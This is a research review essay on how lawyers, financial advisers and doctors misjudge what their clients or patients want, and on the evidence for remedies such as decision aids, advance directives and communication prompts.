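Researchers have hardly ever asked a lawyer to predict what a particular client wants and then asked the client the same question. Most of the evidence on lawyers comes from interviews and recorded meetings, so there are no error rates or kappas like those for doctors. One reason is that lawyers rarely let researchers observe their meetings with clients. Rosenthal's *Comment on "Obstacles to the Study of Lawyer-Client Interaction"* discusses how Brenda Danet and her colleagues spent heavily on trying to observe such meetings and never managed to. Sarat and Felstiner (1986), who did gain access for *Law and Strategy in the Divorce Lawyer's Office*, blame the difficulty on confidentiality rules, lawyers' busy routines and researchers' failure to convince lawyers that such research is needed. Financial advisers are easier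 to study, because researchers can measure a client's attitude to risk and look up what the client owns.

### Plaintiffs who said they were not suing for money

The closest thing to a paired study of lawyers is Tamara Relis's research on medical injury disputes around Toronto. Her 2009 book, *Perceptions in Litigation and Mediation*, draws on 131 interviews, questionnaires and observations of plaintiffs, defendants, lawyers and mediators in 64 disputes over a death or injury. *It's Not About the Money!* (Relis, 2007) compared what plaintiffs wanted with what lawyers thought plaintiffs wanted.

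Almost all the plaintiffs insisted that they were not suing for money, and only a minority mentioned compensation even as a secondary aim. They wanted someone to admit fault, explain what had happened, apologize and acknowledge the harm. They also wanted to prevent it from happening again and to hold the defendants accountable. Most of the lawyers on both sides believed that plaintiffs sued only or mainly for money.

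Relis attributes the gap to the way the legal system works. A man whose wife has died after an operation might want the surgeon to admit a mistake. A court can award him money but normally can't make the surgeon apologize, so his lawyer asks about lost earnings and funeral costs and drafts a claim for those. The lawyers on both sides then negotiate over that claim. The defence lawyer may meet the widower only at formal sessions, and the file contains only a demand for money. Relis calls this dispute transformation and thinks the economics of legal practice reinforce it.

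On this account, some lawyers know what their clients want. Relis writes that plaintiffs' lawyers were more aware of the other aims, but that many quickly turned them into a sum of money because that is all the system can provide. But she also writes that these aims stayed invisible to virtually all lawyers throughout the case, which is hard to reconcile with the first statement. The difference matters because a lawyer who has never realized that his client wants an apology has misjudged her, while one who knows but talks only about money may be neglecting her wishes or may be concentrating on the one thing he can get.

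The comparison is also looser than those in the medical studies. Relis compared the views of plaintiffs and lawyers from "the same or similar" cases, so some of those who disagreed may not have been involved in the same case. A lawyer's opinion of why plaintiffs generally sue may also differ from his opinion of why a particular client is suing. The sociologist Robert Dingwall (2012), reviewing *Perceptions in Litigation and Mediation*, adds that some lawyers appeared in several of the disputes, that Relis could not always interview the plaintiff or the physician, and that she observed only seven sessions. He thinks the data are too thin to support her comparisons of men and women. He objects less to her main findings, which he calls familiar.

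Plaintiffs may also have understated their interest in money, since few people like to say that they are suing over a relative's death for money. And someone who says truthfully that she cares most about an apology might still reject a settlement that offered nothing else. To measure how much plaintiffs value an apology, researchers would have to ask how much compensation they would give up for one. Some would give up a lot. After a death from domestic violence, an Ohio family agreed to reduce a jury award of $3.75 million when the City of Blanchester apologized, allowed a statue for victims of domestic violence at the police station and helped to set up a prevention program. We can't infer from one case how common such preferences are, but it shows that a lawyer who asks only about money can miss a settlement that the client would prefer.

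### Explanations and apologies in mediation

In mediation, a neutral person helps the two sides reach a settlement, and can arrange things that a court would not order. As Dingwall describes Relis's findings, plaintiffs came hoping to tell their story and to hear an explanation, an expression of regret or an acceptance of fault, while lawyers treated the session as part of their litigation strategy. The lawyers preferred mediators who made clients face the realities of the justice system. Clients preferred mediators who let them talk and made the lawyers deal with the dispute's emotional side. The defendants mostly kept quiet, which frustrated the plaintiffs.

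The silence was partly because lawyers did not trust the confidentiality of mediation and feared that the other side would later use any concession against their clients. Relis dismisses this fear. Dingwall takes it more seriously, because experienced advocates are good at hinting at evidence they cannot formally introduce. If he is right, a defence lawyer might understand that the plaintiff wants an apology and still advise his client, the surgeon, not to give one. The plaintiff's lawyer has less excuse for ignoring the wish, though he can't make the other side speak.

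### Why clients seldom complain

If lawyers often missed what their clients wanted, one might expect the clients to be dissatisfied, but survey results are mixed. Linda Smith (1998), in *Medical Paradigms for Counseling*, cites a *Consumer Reports* survey of 30,000 readers in which 27% of those who had hired a lawyer for an adversarial matter were dissatisfied. Of all the services the magazine had surveyed, only diet programs had scored worse. But Melville, Stephen and colleagues (2012), in *He did everything he possibly could for me*, report that most studies find clients highly satisfied with their own lawyer, even though many of them distrust the profession.

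Melville and colleagues interviewed 30 people who had made medical malpractice claims through a specialist firm in the north of England. Sixteen had settled and 14 had withdrawn on their lawyer's advice. Even those who were happy with their lawyer were dissatisfied with some part of their claim, and the researchers conclude that lawyers are very successful at deflecting dissatisfaction onto others in the system. Most clients use a lawyer only once or twice, so they have little to compare the service with. A client who never got the explanation she wanted may blame the hospital rather than her lawyer, much as Susan, who regretted her mastectomy, never complained about her surgeon. So a client's satisfaction with her lawyer doesn't show that the lawyer understood what she wanted. The firm was also reluctant to let the researchers contact some disgruntled clients, so the sample probably makes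 lawyers look better than they are.

The researchers could check a few of the claimants' statements against the firm's files, and some did not match. Most claimants said they had found the firm by asking friends and family or by searching online, but the files recorded 14 referrals from other law firms, nine of them for a fee, and only five from a friend or relative. The claimants need not have been dishonest, since some had approached another firm first, felt that it had turned them away, and may not have thought of that as a referral. There are no such files on why people decide to sue, so Relis's readers can rely only on what the plaintiffs said.

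### How much clients care about the process

Lawyers can also understand what result a client wants but misjudge how the client wants to get there. Melville and colleagues review research on procedural justice showing that litigants may be satisfied with the outcome of a case and still think the process unfair, or the reverse. In interviews by Hilary Sommerlad, English clients on legal aid said little about their lawyer's legal competence but appreciated prompt work, clear and honest advice, and a lawyer who listened. Lawyers, by contrast, tend to think that good service means getting the best outcome, which in a malpractice claim means the most compensation.

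Shestowsky (2014), in *The Psychology of Procedural Preference*, asked litigants in several American court systems to rate procedures such as negotiation, mediation, arbitration and trial. She asked them soon after their cases were filed, and their views might have changed later as they gained experience of the courts and heard more from their lawyers. Her survey measures what litigants want at that stage. To find out how often lawyers misjudge it, researchers would also have to ask each litigant's lawyer to predict the client's ratings. Such a study would be inexpensive because it would need no observer in the lawyer's office.

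### Lawyers who steer their clients

A lawyer who knows what the client wants may try to change it. In his 1974 book *Lawyer and Client*, Douglas Rosenthal contrasted a traditional model, in which the lawyer takes control, with a participatory one, in which the client helps make the decisions. In his study of personal injury claims, he found lawyers more comfortable with the traditional model. In his blog summary *Who's lawyer who's client* (2008), the legal sociologist John Flood emphasizes the role of the contingent fee, under which the lawyer takes a share of whatever the client wins.

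In an invented example, a lawyer who takes a third of any settlement has spent 20 hours on a case when the insurer offers $60,000. Another 100 hours of work would raise the offer to $90,000. If the client accepts now, the lawyer earns $20,000, or $1,000 an hour. Holding out would bring the client an extra $20,000 but the lawyer only $10,000, or $100 for each additional hour, so he has an incentive to settle and take on a new case. He also earns nothing from getting the client an apology.

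According to Flood, Rosenthal found that active clients usually got better results, but that most clients could not cope with the lawyer's reasoning and guile. The clients' efforts may not fully explain the better results, since people with stronger cases or more education may also be more active. Still, the finding casts some doubt on the belief of lawyers who think clients do best by leaving things to them.

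Over 33 months, Sarat and Felstiner followed one side of 40 divorce cases in Massachusetts and California and taped about 115 meetings between lawyers and clients. Most cases did not end in a contested hearing. Most commonly, the lawyer persuaded a somewhat reluctant client to try for a settlement. The two first discussed how the courts work, then which issues to settle and which to fight, and finally how the client would have to behave for a settlement to succeed.

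They analyse one typical meeting in detail. The client, whom they call Jane Carroll, had moved out of the house she owned with her husband so that mediation could go ahead. She saw this as a major sacrifice. Her husband then hired a lawyer he had described as the meanest in town, and got a court order barring her from the property without giving her a chance to object. At the meeting she kept returning to the order. Her own lawyer told her that such orders were very common, and that the judge might have signed this one by accident while clearing a stack of papers.

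The lawyer almost certainly noticed what upset her, but his description of the courts as hurried and careless prepared her for the argument that she should settle. Whether he served her well depends on what she would have wanted if she had known as much about the courts as he did. Her therapist, too, had said that fighting the order might not be in her long-term interest, even if it put right a legal wrong. The lawyer may have helped her reach an informed preference, or he may have talked her into his own. If people construct many of their preferences in conversation, as Slovic thinks, we can't tell which from the transcript alone, and Sarat and Felstiner did not set out to measure it.

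These lawyers may not be typical. Only slightly more than a quarter of the lawyers the researchers approached found a client willing to take part, and the lawyers chose which clients to ask. Few of the lawyers who took part were prominent or had wealthy clients. Sarat and Felstiner think they resemble the lawyers people of ordinary means would hire. *Law and Social Relations*, a later paper by Sarat and Felstiner on the same meetings, reports that lawyers and clients arrived with different agendas, and describes clients as both resisting and accepting the lawyer's authority.

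More recent work suggests that some lawyers now ask clients to do more of the talking. Bessière, Mille and Schütz (2024), in *Putting the client to work*, find that family lawyers often give clients tasks in their own cases, including stating their goals, supplying information for the file and playing their part at the hearing. A lawyer who asks for the client's goals has less need to guess. But a client who has never been through a divorce may name the goals she thinks a lawyer expects to hear, so asking once may not be enough.

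### What lawyers can say in their defence

Some clients want things that no lawyer could get for them. Linda Smith gives the examples of an abandoned spouse who can't prevent the divorce, a thief who can't avoid jail and a tenant who will certainly be evicted. The lawyer may be able to delay the eviction a little or shorten the sentence, but can't prevent either. Smith argues that laying out the alternatives and asking such clients which one best meets their goals can seem like a cruel joke. The lawyer's first task is to break the bad news clearly and with sympathy, as doctors learn to do.

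Malpractice claims have a similar limit. Melville and colleagues point out that under a fault-based system such as England's, money is the only good outcome that winning guarantees. An apology, or evidence that the hospital has learned from its mistake, may not follow. Dingwall goes further, asking whether a public justice system should try to meet people's emotional needs at all. He says many scholars would argue that courts help people to settle precisely because they treat personal troubles impersonally. This is a fair objection to Relis's proposals for reform, but a weaker defence of a lawyer who doesn't know what his client wants, because he can't warn her that the court won't provide it.

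Clients' aims may also change during a case. When Melville and colleagues did their research, English hospitals had no duty to tell patients that an accident had happened, so a lawyer often had to investigate before anyone knew whether there was a claim. A widower who sued to find out how his wife died might have his answer once the experts had reported, and then care more about money. A lawyer who had ignored his first aim would then seem to have judged him correctly. Relis's evidence suggests that aims don't usually change in this way, at least in Toronto, since plaintiffs gave her the same kinds of reasons whether their cases had been going on for months or years.

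Under the American Bar Association's model rules, the client sets the objectives and the lawyer consults the client about the means. The client also decides whether to settle and, in a criminal case, how to plead. Another rule, which Smith quotes, requires lawyers to explain matters well enough for the client to make informed decisions.

In *McCoy v. Louisiana* (2018), the US Supreme Court enforced a similar division under the Constitution. Robert McCoy, charged with murdering three members of his estranged wife's family, insisted that he was innocent and had been out of the state. His lawyer thought the evidence was overwhelming and, over McCoy's repeated objections, told the jury that McCoy was the killer, hoping to spare him the death penalty. The jury sentenced McCoy to death. The Supreme Court ordered a new trial by six votes to three, holding that a defendant may insist on maintaining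 his innocence even if his lawyer believes confessing offers the best chance of avoiding execution.

McCoy's lawyer knew what his client wanted, because McCoy had told him. He overrode McCoy's wishes because he thought keeping him alive was more important. Mulley and colleagues would ask what McCoy would have chosen if he had fully understood his chances, and a lawyer in that position might sincerely believe that McCoy would have chosen to admit guilt. The court did not let the lawyer act on such a belief. On the choice of whether to admit guilt, at least, American law protects the objective that the client states after hearing the lawyer's advice, however unwise the lawyer thinks it.

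### Financial advisers and attitudes to risk

A financial adviser has to judge how much risk a client is willing to take for the chance of a higher return. This judgment is easier to test than a lawyer's judgment of a plaintiff's motives, because researchers can measure the client's attitude to risk and compare it with the adviser's prediction. Roth and Voskort (2014), in *Stereotypes and false consensus*, asked financial professionals and students to predict other people's risk preferences. The participants received each person's demographic details and self-assessment of how much risk they took.

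The participants used the self-assessments, but they also stereotyped people by their demographic details. Their predictions also leaned towards their own attitude to risk, even though they could see the other person's self-assessment. Roth and Voskort call this a false consensus effect. Researchers have suspected doctors of the same habit, which they call projection.

Leuermann and Roth (2012) had reported similar results in a working paper, in which professionals predicted risk preferences more accurately than non-professionals. Participants relied mainly on the self-assessment and gender. They also used their own attitude to risk as a reference point, and on average thought they were more tolerant of risk than the person they were judging. Young professionals relied less on their own attitude than senior professionals or non-professionals did.

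Using oneself as a guide is not always a mistake. An adviser who had never met a client would have little else to go on. Say she puts her own tolerance for risk at 8 out of 10, has met *n* clients whose average is 5, and counts herself as one more person. If she knows nothing else about a new client, a reasonable guess is the average of everyone she knows about:

guess = (8 + 5*n*) / (*n* + 1)

With no previous clients she would guess 8, after two clients 6, and after 99 clients 5.03, so her own attitude would hardly count by then. Senior advisers should therefore rely on their own attitudes least, yet in the working paper they did so more than their younger colleagues. Their clients may have tended to resemble them, or they may have seldom found out when they were wrong, since a client whose portfolio is too cautious or too risky may not notice until the market moves sharply.

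In these experiments the professionals only made predictions from written descriptions. In *Retail Financial Advice: Does One Size Fit All?* (2017), Stephen Foerster and three colleagues studied what advisers do with real clients' money. Using data on Canadian households, they tested whether differences in the riskiness of clients' portfolios were better explained by the clients' own attributes, including risk tolerance, age, investment horizon and financial sophistication, or by which adviser each client had.

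The adviser's identity explained considerably more of the variation than all the client attributes together. Cautious clients might choose cautious advisers, which would produce the same pattern even if no adviser ignored a client's wishes. Foerster and colleagues therefore also allowed for fixed differences between clients, which is possible when the same person has had more than one adviser, and found that the adviser still mattered. How an adviser invested his own money also strongly predicted how he invested his clients'.

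That resembles the false consensus effect, but the portfolios don't show what the advisers believed about their clients. Some advisers may have assumed that clients felt as they did about risk. Others may have known that some clients were more nervous than others, but still put them all into the funds they owned themselves because they thought one strategy was best for everybody. Clients with no firm view may also have accepted whatever the adviser suggested.

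## What reduces misjudgement

A financial adviser who puts every client into the funds he owns himself may already know that some of them are nervous. If so, training him to read clients better would not help those clients. Doctors can need different remedies for what looks like the same mistake. Three doctors might each give a woman with heavy bleeding a hysterectomy she would refuse if she were better informed. The first misreads her and needs to get better at judging patients. The second suspects she would refuse but needs another way to inform her. The third needs to start asking what she wants.

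Remedies have three separate aims: helping the professional read the client, helping the client form and state an informed preference, and getting the professional to act on that preference. A remedy can achieve one of these and do nothing for the others. The trials are all medical, and many involve people close to death.

### SUPPORT

SUPPORT, whose data on resuscitation wishes several researchers used, was also an attempt to achieve all three aims at once. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation funded it with a series of grants worth millions of dollars (Moskowitz and Nelson, 1995, *The Best Laid Plans*). *A controlled trial to improve care for seriously ill hospitalized patients* (Connors, Dawson and colleagues, 1995) reports the results for 9,105 adults in five American teaching hospitals. All had at least one of nine life-threatening diagnoses, and 47% died within six months.

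For the first two years, the researchers observed 4,301 patients without intervening. Just 47% of physicians knew when their patients preferred to avoid CPR. Physicians wrote 46% of do-not-resuscitate orders within two days of the patient's death. Of the patients who died, 38% had spent at least 10 days in intensive care. Relatives of half the conscious patients who died in hospital said the patient had been in moderate to severe pain at least half the time.

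The researchers then ran a two-year trial with another 4,804 patients, randomizing physicians by specialty group. In the intervention group (2,652 patients), physicians received estimates of each patient's chance of surviving up to six months, the likely result of CPR, and the patient's likely disability after two months. A specially trained nurse met the patient, the family and the physician several times. She asked what the patient wanted, explained the likely outcomes, encouraged the staff to treat pain, and tried to get everyone to talk to one another. The other 2,152 patients received usual care.

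The intervention had almost no effect. In the intervention group, 40% of patients discussed CPR with their physician, compared with 37% in the control group. The table shows the other main results as ratios, where 1 means no difference between the groups.

| Outcome | Ratio, intervention to control | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Do-not-resuscitate orders (whether and when written) | 1.02 | 0.90–1.15 |
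| Physician knew the patient did not want CPR | 1.22 | 0.99–1.49 |
| Days in intensive care, on a ventilator or in a coma before death | 0.97 | 0.87–1.07 |
| Level of reported pain | 1.15 | 1.00–1.33 |
| Use of hospital resources | 1.05 | 0.99–1.12 |

Physicians' knowledge of patients' wishes came closest to improving. The ratio of 1.22 would raise the share of physicians who knew that their patient wanted to forgo CPR from 47% to 52% if it compares odds, or to 57% if it compares the shares themselves. Only about a third of SUPPORT patients wanted to forgo CPR, so either increase would mean that physicians understood two or three more patients in every 100. Even if they had immediately written an order to withhold CPR for each of those patients, the researchers would probably not have detected the difference. The trial informed so few physicians that it leaves open whether better-informed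 ones would have acted differently.

Murphy, Kreling and colleagues (2000), in *Description of the SUPPORT Intervention*, conclude that the hospitals carried out the intervention "vigorously and completely". They report that the nurses averaged 8.5 contacts with each patient and 7.6 with the patient's surrogate, the person who decides for a patient who cannot, but only 3.5 with physicians. The medical team received the survival estimates on time, on the third day, in 83% of cases.

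Their figures suggest that the team often lacked one essential part, the patient's own account of what he or she wanted. In the first week, this account was unavailable in 56% of cases, presumably because many patients were too ill to be interviewed. Of the remaining accounts, 39% reached the team on time, so the team had the patient's stated wishes on time for only about 17% of patients (0.44 × 0.39). Reports from surrogates did better, at 72%, but surrogates often guess wrongly too.

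In *Ineffectiveness of the SUPPORT Intervention*, Lynn, DeVries and colleagues (2000) sorted other researchers' many explanations for the failure into 11 groups. Some critics thought that the nurses were too easy for physicians to ignore, or that the whole approach was too polite. Others thought that it presented the information badly, started too late in each illness, neglected the patients' primary care physicians or measured the wrong outcomes. One group of critics argued that usual care was not seriously flawed. Lynn and her co-authors, several of whom had worked on SUPPORT, examined 10 of the 11 explanations and found some important but none sufficient.

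They took more seriously the remaining explanation, which is that SUPPORT failed because improving one decision at a time is the wrong way to change how people die in hospital. A companion paper, *Rethinking Fundamental Assumptions* (Lynn, Arkes and colleagues, 2000), suggests that hospital routines and social expectations determine much of a patient's care, and that changing those routines or the way hospitals are paid might achieve more. That explanation fits the small change in conversations about CPR, but SUPPORT tested no such reform, so it can't show that one would have worked.

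Relias Media's *Half of dying patients refuse to talk about it* quotes Russell Phillips, one of the SUPPORT researchers, who objected to blaming poor communication on doctors alone. Many patients also did not want to discuss their preferences, and a quarter of those patients did not want life-sustaining treatment. A physician who respects such a patient's silence has to guess, and may provide treatment the patient does not want.

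### Helping the professional read the client

People often improve when they learn what they got wrong. The Akron physicians studied by Druley and colleagues predicted each patient's answers and then interviewed the patient, so they could see their mistakes. Their accuracy rose from about 45% for the first patient to about 80% by the third.

As the physicians improved, their predictions shifted but the patients' answers did not. The improvement therefore probably didn't come from asking more leading questions, which should have shifted the patients' answers too.

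The study is a weak basis for recommending feedback. It had no comparison group of physicians who made predictions without hearing the answers. The starting score of 45% was well below the physicians' average of 67% for the whole study, so part of the rise may have been recovery from an unlucky start. Each physician interviewed between one and ten patients, so the later scores came from fewer physicians, who may not have been typical. Residents did better than senior physicians (71% against 61%), but only four senior physicians took part.

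The physicians also did not clearly learn to tell patients apart. Their accuracy about artificial feeding rose from 29% to more than 50%, but predicting that everyone would refuse it would have been right 74% of the time. Feedback seems to have corrected a false belief about patients in general. Such a correction would also have helped the Dutch oncologists, who underestimated how many patients wanted a prognosis. But a doctor could get the same benefit from a table of what most patients want, or from a statistical tool, and feedback of this kind would add little for her or for her patients with unusual wishes. To find out whether feedback can do better, researchers would have to give it to some physicians at random and compare the groups' kappas.

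An advance directive ought to help with individuals, because it records what a particular patient wants, but the conversation behind it may be poor. California Healthline's *ADVANCE DIRECTIVES* reports that James Tulsky's research group taped 56 conversations about directives between physicians and elderly or seriously ill patients. The conversations averaged five minutes, and the physicians talked for two-thirds of that time. The physicians described degrees of illness vaguely and did not explore what the patients wanted.

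The main trial of advance directives tested relatives rather than doctors. In *Advance directives as acts of communication* (2001), Ditto and colleagues recruited 401 outpatients aged 65 or older, each of whom had chosen a surrogate, usually a spouse or child. The surrogates predicted whether the patient would want four life-sustaining treatments in nine imagined illnesses. One group had no help. The others first read a directive the patient had completed, covering either specific medical situations or the patient's general values, and some also discussed it with the patient.

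None of this made the surrogates significantly more accurate, for any illness or treatment. This is surprising, because some of them had just read the patient's answers to similar questions. They may have been unwilling to predict a choice they disliked, or unable to apply the directive to illnesses it did not mention, but the result does not show which. When the patient had no earlier directive, discussing the new one did make both people feel that the surrogate understood the patient better. A conversation can therefore make both people more confident without making the surrogate more likely to be right.

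Directives may be more useful to people who don't know the patient. In the parallel study of doctors by Coppola and colleagues, neither kind of directive improved the predictions of primary care physicians, who already knew the patients. Emergency and critical care physicians, who had never met them, were the least accurate without a directive, but became more accurate in some of the imagined illnesses after reading the one about specific medical situations. The benefit was modest and comes from a single study, but these are the doctors who most often decide whether to start life support.

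Studies of surrogates for people with dementia have had mixed results on whether talking helps. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 34 articles, most of which tested surrogates' predictions about dementia or another loss of mental capacity. Median accuracy was 71%, and about half of the results were between 64% and 75%.

In a study of 300 pairs of patients and surrogates, surrogates had 1.89 times the odds of being right about the patient's wishes if the patient had talked to them in detail about end-of-life care. In a survey of 2,750 pairs, surrogates who had had those conversations were less likely to say they were unsure, but no less likely to be wrong. Neither study randomly assigned people to have a conversation. Families who talk about dying may already know one another better, which could explain the greater accuracy in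 the first study.

Only three of the articles tested ways of improving surrogates' understanding, and all three were small:

- In a study of 60 pairs, surrogates who listened to the patient discuss values with a researcher predicted better than those who did not.
- In a study of 14 pairs, surrogates who watched a video about advanced dementia were all correct, compared with a third of those who only heard a description. There were only eight pairs in the video group, and three possible answers.
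- In nursing homes, 36 residents stated their preferences on video. Relatives and staff were right 58% and 66% of the time in the two groups that received the intervention, and 43% of the time in the control group.

These results are encouraging, but Ditto and colleagues ran a larger trial and found no effect. The dementia video may also have worked by persuading surrogates that nearly everyone would refuse aggressive treatment, rather than by teaching them what the patient wanted. In the nursing homes, relatives and staff could rely on the resident's own words, which is closer to being told the answer than to becoming a better judge.

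Clayton and colleagues describe another approach, used in a program for people with early signs of dementia. A relative predicts the person's answers to a questionnaire, and then the two compare the predictions with the real answers and discuss the differences. This gives relatives the kind of feedback the Akron physicians had, about the one person whose wishes they need to know. The researchers analysed seven recorded conversations, the shortest under three minutes, to see how couples reached an understanding. They did not test whether the relatives' predictions improved.

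### Helping the client form an informed preference

Research on decision aids is more extensive. In *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions*, Stacey, Lewis and colleagues (2024) pooled 209 randomized trials with 107,698 participants and 71 decisions, from heart treatment to cancer screening. The paper is the latest version of a review that Cochrane, an international network of medical reviewers, first published in 2003.

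| Outcome | Decision aid compared with usual care | Trials | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, out of 100 | 11.9 points higher | 107 | High |
| Accurate idea of the risks | 1.94 times as likely | 25 | High |
| Choice that matches informed values | 1.75 times as likely | 21 | Moderate |
| Leaving the decision to the clinician | 0.72 times as likely | 21 | High |
| Regret about the decision | No clear difference | 22 | High |

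The gain in knowledge is among the best-established findings in this field. Usual care sometimes included no information at all, so the comparison is partly between some information and none, but many clinics face that same choice. Consultations were only 1.5 minutes longer when the clinician used the aid with the patient, and no longer when the patient used it beforehand.

The effect on matching is less certain because only a small share of the trials measured it, according to Cochrane's public summary, *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions*. It is also hard to interpret, because a choice can fail to match informed values either when the patient knows too little or when she chooses something that goes against her values. In the survey of breast reconstruction, 43% of the women both knew enough and had the treatment that matched their preferences, while 61% had the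 matching treatment whatever they knew. Teaching every woman enough to pass the knowledge test would have raised the first figure to about 61%, or 1.4 times as many, even if none had chosen differently. In trials that score matching the same way, some of the 1.75 probably comes from knowledge alone.

Decision aids change some choices, but patients who use one usually choose what they would have chosen anyway. In the 2017 edition of the review, patients who used a decision aid were 14% less likely to choose major elective surgery and 12% less likely to choose the blood test that screens for prostate cancer. If 50 in every 100 patients would otherwise have had an operation, about 43 would have it after using a decision aid. This change is much smaller than in the trials that Mulley and colleagues chose as examples. In one of those, the share of women choosing chemotherapy fell from 87% to 57%.

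The trials did not show that patients end up better off. Regret hardly differed between groups, but it may be a poor measure because patients tend to be content with whatever treatment they had. A better measure would be whether patients got the results they said they cared about. Cochrane's *Do decision aids help people make decisions about healthcare* notes that no study measured this.

The review also has no results on how well doctors judged what their patients wanted, so it doesn't show whether decision aids reduce misjudgement. Decision aids can leave the doctor with less to guess, because a patient who knows the options, has thought about them and expects to take part is more likely to say what she wants.

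Most decision aids include some form of values clarification, an exercise that helps people work out what matters to them. Patients may rate the importance of each possible result, or choose between pairs of them. The main results of the 2024 review by Stacey and colleagues do not compare aids with and without such exercises, and the review's definition of a decision aid already requires some help with clarifying values. *The Meaning of Screening*, a study of an educational game about prenatal testing, nevertheless credits the review with showing that aids lead to better-matched choices when they include these exercises. The review does report that patients who used an aid scored about eight points lower on a measure of indecision about their values.

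Feeling clearer about one's values is worth something, but it doesn't prove that the exercise uncovered an existing preference. As Slovic might point out, the patient may have built one while filling in the form. The exercise's design also matters, since the older Canadians who rated general values one at a time revealed almost nothing about the treatment they would choose. It would be more useful to ask the woman with heavy bleeding how many more months of bleeding she would put up with to avoid surgery than to ask whether she cares about avoiding surgery and about ending the bleeding, since she probably cares about both.

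### Getting the professional to ask and act

A doctor can't act on a preference that nobody has mentioned, so most researchers trying to reduce misjudgement have tried to get doctors to raise the subject. The best-known method is Jumpstart, a short guide that prepares the clinician, and in some versions the patient, for a conversation about the goals of care. In *Effect of a Patient and Clinician Communication-Priming Intervention* (2018), Randall Curtis and his collaborators tested a version for both clinicians and patients, randomizing 132 clinicians who were treating 537 seriously ill outpatients.

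The guide prompted more conversations about goals. At the next visit, 74% of patients in the Jumpstart group reported one, compared with 31% in the other group. Clinicians recorded one for 62% of the Jumpstart group and 17% of the other. Patients in the Jumpstart group also rated the communication more highly, and were no more anxious or depressed afterwards. However, only 27% of the clinicians the researchers considered eligible volunteered, and doctors who join a study about talking to patients may respond better to a reminder than those who do not.

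It is less clear that Jumpstart helped patients get the care they wanted. Three months later, 70% of the Jumpstart group and 57% of the others said their care matched their goals, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.08). Among patients whose goals had not changed, the figures were 73% and 57%, a difference less easily explained by chance (p = 0.03). But the conversation might have affected which patients changed their goals. If so, randomization no longer ensures that the patients being compared were alike.

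Even a large increase in conversations about goals might not make clinicians much better judges. Modes and colleagues found that clinicians who had recently discussed goals with a patient were more often right about the patient's main goal, a difference equivalent to being right 64% rather than 50% of the time. If the conversations caused all of that difference, raising the share of patients who have one from 31% to 74% would help clinicians correctly identify the main goal of about six more patients in every 100 (0.43 × 14). That is a worthwhile gain from a short form, but most of the errors would remain.

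The guide had a smaller effect after the researchers simplified it. *Efficacy of a Communication-Priming Intervention* (Lee, Kross and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial of 150 patients at two hospitals, in which patients and clinicians received the guide and recorded discussions rose from 8% to 21%. The researchers then emailed a simpler version to clinicians only, and filled it in from the medical record instead of surveys of patients and relatives, according to the research website Rethinking Clinical Trials. They tested this version on 2,512 patients in three hospitals (Healio, 2023). The difference in recorded discussions was four percentage points, and larger among patients from minority groups, according to GeriPal's *Jumpstarting Goals of Care Convos*.

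A guide built from the medical record can remind a doctor to ask, but it doesn't include what the patient has just said, as the earlier surveys did. That may partly explain the smaller effect, though the trials also differed in their patients and hospitals.

*Enhancing goals of care discussions* (Poco, Shah and Malhotra, 2026) reviewed 51 studies of reminders, alerts and other prompts for clinicians. Prompts multiplied the odds of a recorded discussion by 3.30 overall and by 2.20 in the randomized trials. If clinicians would otherwise record a discussion for 20% of patients, an odds ratio of 2.20 would raise that to about 35%. Prompts increased the odds more when combined with training, new record templates or material for patients (an odds ratio of 4.03, against 1.89 for prompts alone).

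Results varied so much that a new program could have almost any effect, including none, and the reviewers judged none of the randomized trials to be at low risk of bias. They also found less change in the care that followed. Referrals to palliative care rose in 5 of the 19 studies that measured them, and the length of hospital stays did not change in any of five studies.

In *An Intervention to Increase Advance Care Planning Among Older Adults*, Volandes, Chang and colleagues (2025) introduced video decision aids for patients and a half-day course for clinicians at 29 American cancer clinics, in random order. Among 13,800 older patients with advanced cancer, clinicians recorded a conversation about future care for 20.8% before the change and 25.3% after it. The adjusted difference was 6.8 percentage points. Records of decisions to limit life-sustaining treatment did not increase.

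The clinics belonged to three health systems, with very different results:

| Health system | Clinicians who took the course | Video viewings | Recorded conversations, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 516 | 32.7% → 25.3% |
| B | 88% | 2,564 | 22.6% → 33.7% |
| C | 65% | 4,561 | 11.4% → 19.7% |

The system that trained every clinician did worse after the change, while the two whose patients watched far more videos did better. Informing patients may therefore have mattered more than training clinicians, but this evidence is only suggestive because the trial included just three systems and ran entirely during a pandemic.

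*Effect of a multi-component palliative care intervention on goals of care discussions* also found no measurable effect from training and prompts, in this case in an emergency department. Staff received courses, practice with simulated patients, computer prompts and feedback on their performance. They discussed goals with 38.2% of critically ill patients before the program and 40.3% after it. With 153 patients, the study could have missed a moderate effect. Of the 60 conversations that took place, 46 led to a change such as a new resuscitation order or plan of care. Staff may have chosen to talk to the patients whose care most obviously needed changing, so additional conversations might not lead to changes as often.

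*Can Clinical Interventions Change Care at the End of Life*, a review from the 1990s, found that education usually got patients to express more preferences, especially when it combined written material with repeated discussions. Doctors could also learn to use those preferences more, but only through sophisticated teaching. The reviewers thought intensive training and hospital-wide programs were more promising than advance directives.

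### Ranking the remedies

The table ranks the remedies within each aim by the strength of the evidence that they work, with the best-supported first.

| Aim | Remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Helping the professional read the client | 1. Directives about specific situations, for doctors who have never met the patient | One study; helped in some situations |
| | 2. Feedback on predictions | 17 physicians, no comparison group; probably teaches only what most patients want |
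| | 3. Nurses who report the patient's wishes | SUPPORT; a small gain at best |
| | 4. Directives for primary care physicians | One study; no gain |
| Helping the client form an informed preference | 1. Decision aids | 209 trials; strong for knowledge, moderate for matching |
| | 2. Values clarification by itself | Hard to separate from the rest of the decision aid |
| Getting the professional to act | 1. Prompts combined with training or material for patients | Many studies; more recorded conversations, little proof of better-matched care |
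| | 2. Prompts alone | Fewer studies and smaller effects |
| | 3. Nurses and survival estimates | SUPPORT; no effect on treatment |

A list of what helps relatives judge what patients want would be similar to the one for professionals. Hearing or watching the patient would rank first, based on a few very small studies, and written directives would rank last, because a trial of 401 pairs found no benefit from them.

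The table leaves out changes to hospital routines and payment, which Lynn and colleagues favour, because none of these trials tested them. Decision aids have by far the best evidence, but they work by informing the patient rather than the doctor, so they are little use once a patient is too ill to take part. Doctors and relatives most need to guess what the patient wants at that point, and the methods for improving their guesses have the weakest evidence.

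## Whether statistical and language models predict preferences better

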